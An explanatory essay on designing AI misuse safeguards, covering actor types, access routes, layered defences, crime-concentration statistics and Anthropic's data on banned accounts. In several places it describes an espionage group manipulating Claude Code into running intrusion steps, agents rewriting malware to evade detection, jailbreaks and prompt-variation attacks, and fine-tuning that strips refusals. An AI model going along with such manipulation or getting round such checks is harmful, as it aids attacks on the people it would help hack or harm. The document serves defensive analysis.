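# Designing AI misuse safeguards when a few people do most of the harm

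## Misuse safeguards and the people they are meant to stop

AI misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. The harm can range from a batch of spam to a biological weapon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes misuse from mistakes and from cases in which the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. In misuse the adversary is the user, so a developer who wants to prevent it has to think about people, including what they will do after a request fails.

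Misuse safeguards are difficult to design partly because a company usually offers the same model to everybody. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) mentions millions of users and automated checks on trillions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Nearly all of those users want help with code, coursework or a difficult email, but a few want to rob or injure somebody, and the two groups often type much the same thing.

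### Why harmful and harmless requests look alike

Knowledge or a skill is "dual use" if it serves both good and harmful ends, as many computer security skills do. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks so that they can fix the weak points before a criminal finds them. The tester looks for a flaw, writes an exploit (code that turns the flaw into a way in), takes over an account with wider privileges and moves from machine to machine. A criminal would take the same steps. When Anthropic described the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, it said the difference lay in context, meaning who is doing the work and with what authorisation. The text of a request rarely settles either point, because it contains at most the user's own claim.

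Anthropic sorts security requests to Fable 5 into four classes. It prohibits the most dangerous, such as writing ransomware, and intends to allow plainly benign work, such as debugging and installing patches. The two classes in between are "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing and exploit writing, and "low-risk dual use", such as scanning systems that anyone can reach over the internet. Anthropic expects to block the high-risk class until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate, so honest testers are blocked along with attackers. The prohibited class also covers some work that defenders regularly practise, including evading detection and moving data out of a network. Anthropic blocks help with both because it judges that attackers stand to gain far more.

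Legitimate and dangerous work can also look alike in biology, where the stakes are higher. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from work on snake venom, in which researchers isolated the toxic components that make a victim's blood pressure collapse. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives both examples and adds that sophisticated actors know about this ambiguity and disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. The wording of a request is therefore least informative for the people a provider most wants to catch.

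### Uplift

A dangerous request that gets through matters less if the person could have done the same harm without AI. "Uplift" is what an AI system adds to what a person could already do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Investigators tried to estimate how much more harm each actor caused with AI than they would have without it, based on the speed, scale and depth of the operations.

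The baseline moves over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that could find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have helped an attacker a great deal. The same ability would not help an attacker today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

Withholding help that is freely available elsewhere inconveniences honest users and protects hardly anyone. The case for withholding help is much stronger when a malicious actor cannot get it elsewhere. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 could give such an actor significant uplift in biology. It launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would mostly affect legitimate users, and narrowed the block about two months later.

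### Kinds of actor

Uplift also varies with the person. A step-by-step explanation that greatly expands what a novice can do may save an expert only ten minutes. An "actor" here is the person or group behind the misuse, who may hold many accounts. Five rough types of actor are useful for thinking about safeguards.

Some people ask for a bomb recipe out of curiosity, on a dare or to see whether the model will refuse, and have no plan to use the answer. This is not strictly misuse, but the provider may be unable to tell the difference.

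The opportunist would do harm if it were easy. One example is someone who would fake an invoice or a compromising photograph of an ex-partner if a tool did it in one step, but might well drop the idea if the tool blocked the request.

Organised criminals misuse AI for a living and treat blocked requests as a routine part of the work. One French-speaking operator in Anthropic's September 2026 report was a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. The operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, automatically searched their code for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside, and used them to break into companies. The operator also ran an online shop for stolen payment cards.

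State groups have more patience and usually more money. Anthropic attributes another of its cases to a Russian espionage group. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer recognised it.

The last type is someone acting alone who wants to kill a great many people. Such people are presumably very rare. Lack of skill has been one of the obstacles for them, which is why uplift matters so much here. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists among its main concerns that AI could lower the barriers to developing weapons of mass destruction.

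These types are harder to tell apart in an investigation than on paper. Anthropic's investigators used to treat technical sophistication as a clue to who was behind an operation, but they report that it is no longer reliable. A politically motivated hacker with stolen access keys, several unconnected criminals and a state espionage operator each kept up campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic says any of these campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. It chose these cases because they were notable, so they are better evidence of what a single actor can now do than of what misusers typically do.

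### How people reach a model, and what the provider can see

What a provider knows about any of these people depends on how they reach the model.

The most familiar way to use a model is through a chat account. The provider has the account details and the conversations, which Anthropic retains on its consumer plans. It can review an account's history, warn the user or close the account, but it may still know very little about who the user is. On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

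Businesses mostly use a developer interface, or API, which lets their own software send requests to the model, either directly or through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The provider knows its customer but often does not know who is using the model. The user may be the customer's employee, one of the customer's own customers, or someone who has stolen access to the account. One attacker linked to ShinyHunters spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with an API key stolen from a victim.

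Some business customers also have "zero data retention", under which the provider does not store their requests and answers. Automated checks can still run on each exchange in real time, but nobody can look for patterns afterwards. Anthropic stopped offering this by default for its most capable models in June 2026 and began keeping their traffic for 30 days. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt in the hope that one works. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system has flagged something, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

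Banks and other regulated firms found even this hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which the records can stay in the customer's own cloud storage, Anthropic's automated systems scan them for signs of serious misuse, and any warning goes to the customer's staff. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system entered public beta in November 2026. It suits a bank that worries about a stolen key or a rogue employee, but it would do much less to stop a customer that was itself the attacker. Anthropic restricts the system to customers it deems eligible.

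The third route is to download an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The developer then cannot see how the model is used or ban anyone from using it. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, pointed out in 2023 that a developer cannot take back such a release, even if severe harm follows, and will struggle to stop users from removing the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum notes that further training on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo a model's training to refuse. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data before release, but users may be able to put the knowledge back, and much of the same material makes a model useful for vaccine research.

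### The layers of safeguards

A provider that keeps control of its model has more options, and normally uses several at once because each of them fails some of the time. Engineers call this defence in depth. The main layers are these:

- Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Users can sometimes get round it with an unusual prompt, known as a jailbreak.
- Classifiers are smaller automated systems that check requests and answers during the conversation and block those that look harmful. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless as well, a band it calls the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones slip past.
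- Fallback sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic lets users switch this off, in which case the conversation pauses and they can reword the message or choose the weaker model themselves.
- Offline monitoring looks for misuse after the event. Anthropic condenses individual interactions into summaries and then analyses the summaries for worrying patterns across an account. In a newer method, which Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Claude assesses each conversation right after responding and scores how urgently a person should review it.
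- Bans close accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 1.45 million for the second half of 2025. The company can ban for breaches of any of its terms, including its rules on which countries it serves, so this is no count of dangerous people.
- Identity checks require users to show who they are. They make it harder to return under a new name, and they are the basis of trusted access, in which a provider loosens its safeguards for people whose identity and purpose it has checked.
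- Referral hands a case to the police or another authority, which can do things that a company cannot, such as make an arrest. The Frontier Model Forum describes it as a response to severe cases.

### Targeted and universal measures

Some of these layers are universal measures, which apply to every user, and others are targeted measures, which are aimed at particular users the provider thinks are likely to cause serious harm.

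Refusal training, classifiers and fallback apply to every user. They do not depend on knowing who is asking, so they can work on a stranger's first request, but they also treat a toxicologist and a poisoner alike if the two phrase a question the same way. All users therefore face refusals and weaker answers.

Bans and referrals target specific people, so hardly anyone else notices them if the provider has chosen correctly. But the provider needs evidence to choose, and that evidence usually builds up only after an actor has begun misusing the system.

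Offline monitoring is both universal and targeted, because it covers every user's conversations, largely to find the few accounts that deserve a closer look. Providers can require identity checks of all users, or use them in trusted access to identify people who have earned fewer restrictions. They can also use the results of one kind of measure to decide how to apply the other. For example, Shah and colleagues suggest that a developer could restrict access for a user who often triggers its safety monitors.

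In an early account of the trade-off between preventing misuse and allowing legitimate use, Anderljung and Hazell divided misuse into three stages: an actor gains access to a capability, uses it to do harm, and then faces the consequences. Earlier measures tend to be blunter and to obstruct more legitimate use. For example, a rule against any text about violence would block some threats but also crime novels. They therefore preferred later, more targeted measures where those are good enough, and accepted blunt early ones where the possible harm is severe or the later measures work poorly.

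That is sensible, but it is not enough for a company to decide how strict its classifiers should be or how many investigators to hire. Those decisions depend mostly on four questions.

1. How concentrated is the harm? If a handful of actors cause most of it, removing them removes most of the problem. If thousands of people each cause a little, bans will barely dent the total. It also matters whether a few people commit most of the harmful acts or a few acts do most of the damage, because these need not go together.

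2. Can the provider recognise the dangerous few in time? It is easy to list the worst offenders at the end of the year. A safeguard has to pick them out beforehand, from whatever the provider can see, and someone planning a single terrible act may have no history of smaller ones.

3. What do errors cost? Every detector misses some harmful users and flags some harmless ones, and when misuse is rare the harmless can easily outnumber the harmful among those flagged. A wrongly blocked question may cost a student five minutes or hold up a drug project for months. A missed spammer and a missed bioterrorist are not comparable either.

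4. Where do blocked users go? Some give up. Others open a new account, move to a competitor or download an open-weight model that nobody monitors. A provider can count the requests it blocks, but the benefit to society is the harm that then does not happen anywhere.

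## How concentrated offending is, and how to measure it

Criminologists have studied how concentrated crime is for more than fifty years, mostly with police and court records, and have repeatedly found that a small minority of people commits most recorded crime. The exact percentages call for more caution because they depend heavily on which people the researcher counts and how many crimes are divided among them.

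### The evidence from crime records

The best-known study is *Delinquency in a Birth Cohort* (Wolfgang, Figlio and Sellin, 1972). It covered boys born in 1945 who lived in Philadelphia from their tenth birthday to their eighteenth, including those who never had contact with the police. The researchers counted every offence for which the police recorded a contact with a boy, whether or not they arrested him. *The 1945 and 1958 Birth Cohorts* (Wolfgang, Figlio and Tracy, 1982) reports that 3,475 of the 9,945 boys had committed 10,214 offences between them.

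The researchers called the 627 boys with five or more offences "chronic offenders". These boys made up 6% of the cohort and committed 52% of the offences. Their share of the most serious crimes was higher, at 71% of the homicides, 73% of the rapes and 82% of the robberies (Tracy, Wolfgang and Figlio, 1984, *Delinquency in a Birth Cohort II*). The team then repeated the study with 13,160 boys born in 1958 and found that chronic offenders made up 7.5% of the boys and committed 61% of the offences (Tracy, Wolfgang and Figlio, 1990, *Chronic Juvenile Offender*).

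Violent crime in Sweden is more concentrated. *The 1% of the population accountable for 63% of all violent crime* (Falk, Wallinius and colleagues, 2013) linked national registers for 2.4 million people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980, and counted their convictions for violent crimes from 1973 to 2004. About 96% had none. The 24,342 people with three or more convictions were 1% of the population and had 63% of the convictions. Within that group, 2,812 people, roughly one in a thousand of the population, had at least eleven convictions each and together had a fifth of all the convictions.

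Stopping the 1% would prevent less than 63% of violent convictions, because a court can recognise a persistent offender only after several convictions, and by then those crimes have happened. Falk and colleagues estimate that ending every violent career at the third conviction would have prevented 53% of all convictions. That seems too high, because it includes the first three convictions of everyone who went on to a fourth. Subtracting those leaves 75,142 convictions by the study's own counts, or 32% of the total. This is still a lot for a measure aimed at 1% of people, but it is only about half of the 63%. Estimates for any AI safeguard that acts only after a user has built up a record need the same subtraction, because the safeguard can't prevent the misuse already in that record.

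### Among all people or among offenders

In *Ravenous wolves revisited*, Martinez, Lee and colleagues (2017) examined whether a few famous studies had given a misleading picture of how crime is distributed over people. They found 73 studies of this distribution and combined those that reported enough of it to draw a curve. Fifteen of these covered whole populations, including people who had committed no crime, and 27 covered offenders only. Some studies were in both sets.

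| Most active | Their share of crime, among all people | Their share of crime, among offenders only |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 66% | 41% |
| 20% | 82% | 58% |

Crime looks much more concentrated in the middle column because most people commit no recorded crime. In Philadelphia, the same 627 boys were 6% of all boys but 18% of the boys with a police record. Martinez and colleagues found that 20% of the population commits about 80% of crimes. People often quote that figure for 20% of offenders instead, which is well off. An AI provider could make the same mistake by confusing the most active 10% of its users with the most active 10% of its rule-breakers, who are a very different group.

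The results varied little between youths and adults, or between the United States and other countries. They are less useful for the most prolific offenders, because Martinez and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve to all the data, and it gives the top 1% of offenders a negative share of crime. The people who matter most to a provider may be far fewer than 1% of its users, so studies with complete counts, like the Swedish one, are a better guide to them.

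Online populations are much larger than one city's teenage boys, and their activity can be even more concentrated. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg studied about 664,000 registered American voters with Twitter accounts during the 2020 presidential election. They found that 2,107 of them, or 0.3%, shared 80% of the links to false-news sites. These "supersharers" did not appear to use automation, and seem to have shared so many links by retweeting persistently. An earlier study of the 2016 election, by Grinberg and colleagues, found that 0.1% of about 16,000 accounts did nearly 80% of the sharing. Sharing false news is generally legal and takes one click, so these studies are better evidence about easy, repeatable acts than about serious crime.

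Concentration is also common outside crime. *Compared to what?* (Eck, Lee and colleagues, 2017) lists earthquake energy, website visits, journal citations and the mating success of Irish deer, and recommends assuming that a phenomenon is concentrated until valid data suggest otherwise. That is a sensible first guess for AI misuse, but the case for spending money on investigators rather than classifiers depends on how concentrated the misuse is, which this assumption can't establish.

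### Lorenz curves and the Gini coefficient

The standard tools for measuring concentration come from the study of income inequality. Here is an invented example with twenty harmful requests from ten accounts, ordered from the most active account to the least.

| Account | Harmful requests | Cumulative share of accounts | Cumulative share of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10% | 50% |
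| B | 5 | 20% | 75% |
| C | 2 | 30% | 85% |
| D | 1 | 40% | 90% |
| E | 1 | 50% | 95% |
| F | 1 | 60% | 100% |
| G to J | 0 each | 100% | 100% |

Every row of the table can be accurately summarized as "the top x% commit y%". One researcher might report that 10% of accounts send half of the harmful requests, and another that 30% send 85%. Without the table, a reader could not tell that both were describing the same data.

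A Lorenz curve shows concentration at every cutoff, so there is no need to choose one. The horizontal axis shows the cumulative share of accounts, starting with those that sent the most harmful requests, and the vertical axis shows their cumulative share of those requests. If every account had sent the same number of harmful requests, the curve would be a straight diagonal line. The further it bows above the diagonal, the more concentrated the requests are.

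The Gini coefficient reduces the curve to one number. It is the area between the curve and the diagonal, divided by the whole area above the diagonal. It is 0 when all accounts are equally active and close to 1 when one account out of a great many makes all the requests. If n accounts are ranked from 1 (least active) to n (most active), and S is the sum of each account's rank times its share of the requests, the coefficient is (2S − n − 1) / n. In the example S is 8.95, so the coefficient is (17.9 − 11) / 10, or 0.69. Leaving out the four accounts with no harmful requests lowers it to 0.48, although no account's behavior has changed.

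*More Places than Crimes* (Bernasco and Steenbeek, 2016) recommends reporting the Lorenz curve as well as the Gini coefficient. This matters in practice because very different populations can have the same coefficient. In one very large population, a single person might commit half of all offences while everybody else shares the other half equally. In another, half the people might commit no offences while the other half commit equal numbers. Both would have a Gini coefficient of 0.5, but removing the most frequent offender would halve offending in the first population and barely reduce it in the second.

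### When there are fewer events than people

These measures greatly overstate concentration when events are rare. Suppose 1,000 incidents of misuse fall at random on a million accounts that all carry the same risk. About 1,000 accounts will have an incident, so about 0.1% of accounts will be responsible for 100% of misuse, and the Gini coefficient will be about 0.999.

Yet there would be almost no repeat offenders. A thousand incidents form 499,500 possible pairs, and each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of landing on the same account, so the expected number of accounts with two incidents is about 0.5. If the provider banned all 1,000 accounts, next year's incidents should fall by only 0.1%, because the banned accounts were no more dangerous than the rest.

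Real crime data can have the same problem. Researchers in Minneapolis found that all 4,166 robbery calls to the police came from just 2.2% of the city's addresses. Bernasco and Steenbeek point out that even if every call had come from a different address, the figure would have been only 3.6%. Compared with that maximum, 2.2% is much less striking.

Prieto Curiel (2019), in *Is crime concentrated or are we simply using the wrong metrics?*, tested common measures of crime concentration on simulated populations in which everyone had the same risk of becoming a victim. Even when the average person suffers one crime a year, 37% suffer none, purely by luck. At low crime rates, the "top 10%" of victims suffered all the crime. As crime became rarer, the top 10%'s share and the Gini coefficient both rose, even though everyone's risk was still equal. A provider that halved misuse across all users could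 therefore see its concentration figures rise and wrongly conclude that a small group of persistent offenders remained.

### Comparing the data with chance

Researchers can correct for this by working out what chance alone would produce. If events occur independently and everyone has the same average rate, the number of events per person follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ events per person, the probability that someone has exactly k events is λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!. Researchers divide the number of events by the number of people to get λ, calculate how many people should have no events, one event, two events and so on, and compare these numbers with the observed ones.

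The Philadelphia boys had an average of 1.03 offences each, which gives this comparison:

| Offences per boy | Share of boys expected by chance | Actual share of boys |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 65.1% |
| One | 36.8% | 16.2% |
| Two to four | 27.0% | 12.4% |
| Five or more | 0.4% | 6.3% |

If offences had been distributed by chance, about 41 boys would have had five or more, but 627 did. In Sweden, about 350 people would have had three or more violent convictions, but 24,342 did. So chance alone doesn't explain the concentration in either study. But even if everyone in Sweden had been equally violent, the 1% with the most convictions would have had about 15% of them, so the 63% they actually had should be compared with 15%, not 1%.

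When incidents are very rare, accounts with more than one provide most of the information about how concentrated offending is. In the example of the million accounts, the expected number with three incidents by chance is only 0.0002. Even one such account would be good evidence that chance alone did not produce the pattern, although it would hardly change the headline figure.

Incident counts can depart from the Poisson distribution even if no one is persistently more dangerous than anyone else, because one event can set off others. If a user rewords a blocked request forty times in an evening, a provider may log forty incidents for one attempt. It would do better to group such bursts before counting.

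### The criminologists' debate

Most of the debate over how to correct for chance has been about places. *The law of crime concentration and the criminology of place* (Weisburd, 2015) proposed a "law" that crime is concentrated to a similar degree in different cities. In the cities studied, half of the crime occurred on roughly 4 to 6% of street segments (the stretches between two intersections). Other researchers then asked how much of this concentration was due to there being many streets and few crimes. The same question arises when measuring how concentrated misuse is across accounts.

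Bernasco and Steenbeek proposed an adjusted Gini coefficient. It compares the data with the most even distribution possible, in which no street has a second crime until every street has had one. In The Hague, the ordinary coefficient was 0.86 for assaults and 0.73 for break-ins, which suggested that assaults were more concentrated. But there were only 7,135 assaults for 14,375 street segments. The adjusted coefficient for assaults was 0.72, almost the same as for break-ins.

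*Reducing bias in estimates for the law of crime concentration*, by Mohler, Brantingham and colleagues, used simulations to show that this adjustment can overcorrect, making risk look less concentrated than it is. Suppose that only 10,000 of the million accounts pose any risk and that all 10,000 are equally dangerous. The true Gini coefficient is then 0.99. But 1,000 incidents would fall mostly on different accounts, so the adjusted coefficient would be only about 0.1. The Poisson comparison would reveal the concentration, because about 47 accounts would have two or more incidents, compared with 0.5 expected by chance.

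Levin, Rosenfeld and Deckard (2017), in *The Law of Crime Concentration*, used Poisson simulations to study crime in St. Louis between 2000 and 2014. They concluded that the concentration of crime on certain streets was not an artefact of measurement, although chance alone could put a fair number of streets in the top 5%. When they repeated the analysis without the crime-free streets, they found less concentration. Prieto Curiel objects to leaving such places out, and compares it to declaring South Africa equal after looking only at its richest 10%. The objection is a good one when measuring how risk varies across a whole population, but figures for offenders alone are still useful for deciding which known offenders to investigate first.

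Leaving out the crime-free streets does not remove the effect of chance either. Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar (2020), in *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration*, scattered 1,000 simulated crimes at random over 1,000 streets. Half of the crimes landed on 20% of the streets. Among streets with at least one crime, 34% had half of the crimes, compared with the 50% expected if crimes were spread evenly among them. Chalfin and colleagues therefore prefer to scatter the real number of crimes at random many times and report how much more concentrated the actual crimes are. In data from New York, Chicago and Philadelphia, they found that most types of crime are concentrated, but sometimes considerably less than earlier work had suggested.

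Mohler and colleagues try to estimate the underlying risk. They assume that each place has a hidden crime rate and that the recorded number of crimes varies around it by chance. They infer the spread of the hidden rates from the counts, then measure how concentrated those rates are. For homicides in Chicago, the top 5% of grid squares had about 35% of the total in the raw yearly counts, but about 15% in the corrected estimate. The method depends on an assumed shape for the hidden distribution, and it performs poorly when one crime triggers others. In one simulation of that kind, it estimated that the top 5% of places had 52% of the crime when their true share was 22%.

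For AI misuse, random scattering is probably the best starting point because it needs few assumptions and is easy to explain. Estimating hidden rates is worthwhile when a provider wants to compare periods or types of misuse with very different numbers of incidents. Whichever method it uses, a provider that publishes a "top x%" figure should also publish the number of incidents and accounts so that others can check the figure against chance.

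Chalfin and colleagues distinguish concentration, which describes one period, from persistence, which means that the same places have the most crime from one period to the next. Levin and colleagues found that crime in St. Louis was about equally concentrated each year, but the worst streets changed. If AI misuse behaved like this, banning last year's worst users would do little about next year's. A provider can check by taking the accounts with the most incidents in one period and measuring their share of incidents in the next. To do this, it needs to leave those accounts open or use data from before it closed them. Identifying the worst offenders in advance is harder than measuring persistence.

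### What the records leave out

All of these studies count recorded crime, but victims do not report every offence, the police do not solve every report, and courts do not convict every suspect. Falk and colleagues acknowledge that convictions reflect only a small part of all offending. Their data also exclude sexual offences, anything people did before the age of 15, and first-generation immigrants. The Philadelphia figures cover more because they include police contacts that led to no arrest, but they still depend on whom the police chose to stop.

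These gaps could make offending look either less or more concentrated than it is. Take someone who commits 100 offences, each with a 1% chance of leading to a conviction. That person will have one conviction on average, and has a more than one-in-three chance of having none. In the register, they could look the same as someone convicted of the only offence they ever committed, or someone who never committed any. Conviction data may therefore understate how much the most active people do, especially if they are also good at avoiding capture. But police may also watch people with a record more closely and catch them more often, which would exaggerate how much more they offend than everyone else.

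Records of banned AI accounts have the same weaknesses, and they also don't reliably show which accounts belong to the same person. Sweden gives each resident a personal identification number, so researchers can attach every conviction to the right person. An AI provider mostly sees only accounts. If one actor spreads 200 incidents over 200 accounts, the records look as if 200 people each offended once. Misuse could then pass every test for randomness across accounts even if a single group were responsible for all of it. A provider needs to link accounts, for instance through shared payment details, before it can say much about how concentrated misuse is among actors.

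### Many small acts or a single terrible one

So far "concentration" has meant that a few actors commit most of the harmful acts, which can be called frequency concentration. Severity concentration means that a few acts cause most of the total harm. Spam may have high frequency concentration but low severity concentration, since a handful of operators can send most of the messages while no single message does much damage. Mass killings may show the opposite pattern, since hardly anyone commits more than one, but one can do more harm than thousands of lesser crimes.

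The crime studies disagree about how closely the frequency and severity of offending are related. In Philadelphia, the chronic offenders accounted for 52% of all offences and 71% of homicides, so the most frequent offenders were also the most dangerous. But homicides were rare among these boys, so the 71% is based on few cases. In Sweden, people with only one or two violent convictions accounted for 37% of all violent convictions and 41% of those for aggravated violence, which covers murder, manslaughter, and aggravated assault and robbery. People with eleven or more accounted for 20% of all violent convictions and 17% of the aggravated ones.

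Part of the difference probably comes from what the studies counted. The Philadelphia researchers counted offences of every kind, many of them trivial, and boys with five offences are plausibly more violent than boys with one. The Swedish researchers counted only violent crimes. They also had no data on time served, and they note that some people with one or two convictions may have spent long periods in prison, where they could not add more.

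Terrorism shows how heavily deaths can be concentrated in a few attacks. A 2007 study by Clauset, Young and Gleditsch of attacks worldwide since 1968 found that the number of deaths per attack has a heavy tail, meaning that very large attacks are rare but far more common than they would be if deaths followed something like the bell curve of human height. The larger attacks roughly followed a power law with an exponent of about 2.4. Under such a law, attacks that kill at least 1,000 people are only about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 100, and the same ratio holds between 100 and 10. In an idealised distribution with this exponent, the deadliest 1% of attacks would cause about 27% of all deaths, and the deadliest 10% about half.

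When harm has a heavy tail, past averages can be badly misleading. Several years of records may include only small events, which keeps the estimated average low until one event adds more harm than all the earlier ones combined. A provider that has seen many minor cases but no catastrophe therefore knows less about its risk than it might think.

The worst event also need not come from a repeat offender. If severity had nothing to do with experience, every violent crime would be equally likely to be the worst. In Sweden, people with one or two convictions committed 37% of violent crimes, so they would have had a 37% chance of committing the worst one of the period. Targeting everyone with three or more convictions would not have reduced that chance.

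The true chance could well be higher for the most extreme acts. Someone who commits a massacre often dies or goes to prison for life, and so has no opportunity to reoffend. Someone who spends months preparing one also has good reason to avoid smaller offences that would attract attention. An AI provider might see a few dual-use biology questions from such a person and no earlier violations.

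## What is known about who misuses AI

Nobody has a register of AI misuse like the Swedish register of convictions. Most of the evidence comes from AI companies, which publish case studies and occasionally statistics about the accounts they ban. Outside researchers are mostly limited to studying the few places where people use AI in public.

### A year of banned accounts

The main dataset, from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The company found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Guru and colleagues chose accounts for which they had enough detail to work out what the actor had done, so the 832 are not a random sample of all the accounts banned for such activity.

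The study summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue has 14 broad aims, or tactics, such as avoiding detection, and lists specific techniques under each. The matching produced 13,873 observations, or about 17 per account. The median account used 16 different techniques, so the study seems to count each technique only once per account. If so, the data show which techniques each actor used but not how often, and someone who wrote one phishing email would look the same as someone who wrote ten thousand.

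Most of the actors used Claude to prepare attacks, and 560 of them (67%) used it to write malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, or spreading from machine to machine inside a network the attacker has already breached.

### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues rated each actor from 0 to 100 on the AI Risk Enablement Score, which combines the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm the actor sought, and the actual or potential impact.

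Security teams traditionally calculate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of the three is zero. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attacker who finds no weakness can't get in. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which actors deserve the most attention, so they added the three instead. In one of their examples, someone uses Claude to build working malware but has no known victim yet. That person would score zero under multiplication, even though this is when a provider would most want to step in. They also mention a beginner who produces a dangerous exploit by accident, with no harmful intent.

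Suppose each part is scored from 0 to 10, and an actor gets 9 for threat, 9 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact. Multiplying the scores gives 0, but adding them gives 18 out of 30, or 60 on a scale of 100.

Because the score is a sum of points, it measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether the attack will succeed. It also can't show whether a few accounts do most of the harm. The average score was 46.8, so the maximum of 100 is only about twice the average, whereas the damage from two attacks can differ by a factor of a thousand. The eight highest-scoring accounts, about 1% of the total, could have at most 2% of all the points, even if they had done nearly all the damage.

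### Risk and activity

Attackers' technical skill and the number of techniques they tried were both only weakly related to how dangerous they were. Skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the whole score, so each accounts for only 7% or 8% of the variation in risk. Skill was also only weakly related to the number of techniques. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

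The tasks actors used Claude for were a better guide to risk. The 54 who used it for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, about ten points above everyone else, and Guru and colleagues found no other technique that indicated risk nearly as well. Part of the gap may be built into the score, because an attacker moving through a victim's network has already had some impact.

The clearest example is a state-sponsored espionage group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025. The group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for delegating programming work to an AI agent, into trying to break into organisations around the world. It connected the agent to freely available security tools and built software that let the agent move from one stage of an attack to the next. Claude carried out the steps and made tactical decisions, and people intervened at a few key moments. The group compromised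 government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

It scored 100, the highest possible, with 30 techniques across 13 of the 14 tactics. That is nearly twice the median number of techniques, but dozens of medium-risk actors had a similar range, and several low-risk actors used more than 30. A provider that first investigated the accounts using the most techniques would have worked through many less serious cases before reaching this one.

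Guru and colleagues conclude that the highest-risk actors are "not always the loudest or the most prolific". For a provider with few investigators, this is the study's most important finding, because it means that ranking accounts by activity is a poor way to find the most dangerous ones. However, the evidence is about the variety of techniques each actor used, which is only a rough proxy for how active they were.

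The way Anthropic selected the accounts may also have weakened the correlation. An account could come to its attention by doing many suspicious things or one very alarming thing, while accounts that did neither were more likely to escape notice. Missing these less active and less dangerous accounts makes activity and danger look less related than they are, so the correlation among all misusers could well be stronger than 0.27.

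The share of actors at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers used a median of 16 techniques in both halves, but they shifted towards work inside breached networks. For example, searching a victim's systems for user accounts became 8.9% more common, while phishing became 8.6% less common. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise in risk. They also describe the number of attackers using AI as growing, but a changing mix among 832 selected accounts can't establish that.

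If more attackers work inside networks, that behavior will become less useful for identifying the worst of them. Guru and colleagues expect the software that attackers build around the model, like the espionage group's, to become a better sign. Anthropic's September 2026 report, published three months later, gave reasons to doubt that this sign will stay useful either. By then, attackers in every class the company investigated were using the group's methods, partly because anyone can download similar software. Several of the most serious breaches in the report also came from operations in which a person directed every step.

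### The mix of actors and harms

The September report covers hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and illicit distillation, which means secretly collecting a model's answers on a huge scale to train a rival model. The actors include state propaganda institutions, commercial spyware vendors, criminals and lone activists. Four of the cases show that the amount of AI use can be a poor measure of the harm.

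| Actor | Use of Claude | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| A French advertising company running fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 sites | Little sign of real readers |
| A Chinese studio running dating apps | About 2.4 million messages in two weeks | At least 25,000 people chatted with AI characters on apps that promised humans |
| A lone political hacker | A campaign against 42 organisations | Access to at least 14, and a public search tool that exposed people linked to a political movement |
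| A scientist using a reseller's account | About an hour | A complete grant application for dual-use research on poxviruses, with no known harm |

The scientist may not have misused Claude. Anthropic does not claim that any of the researchers in its biology cases intended harm, and it banned several of them for using Claude from countries it doesn't serve. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company has not said that any of these users is a future bioterrorist, and it might not be able to tell if one were.

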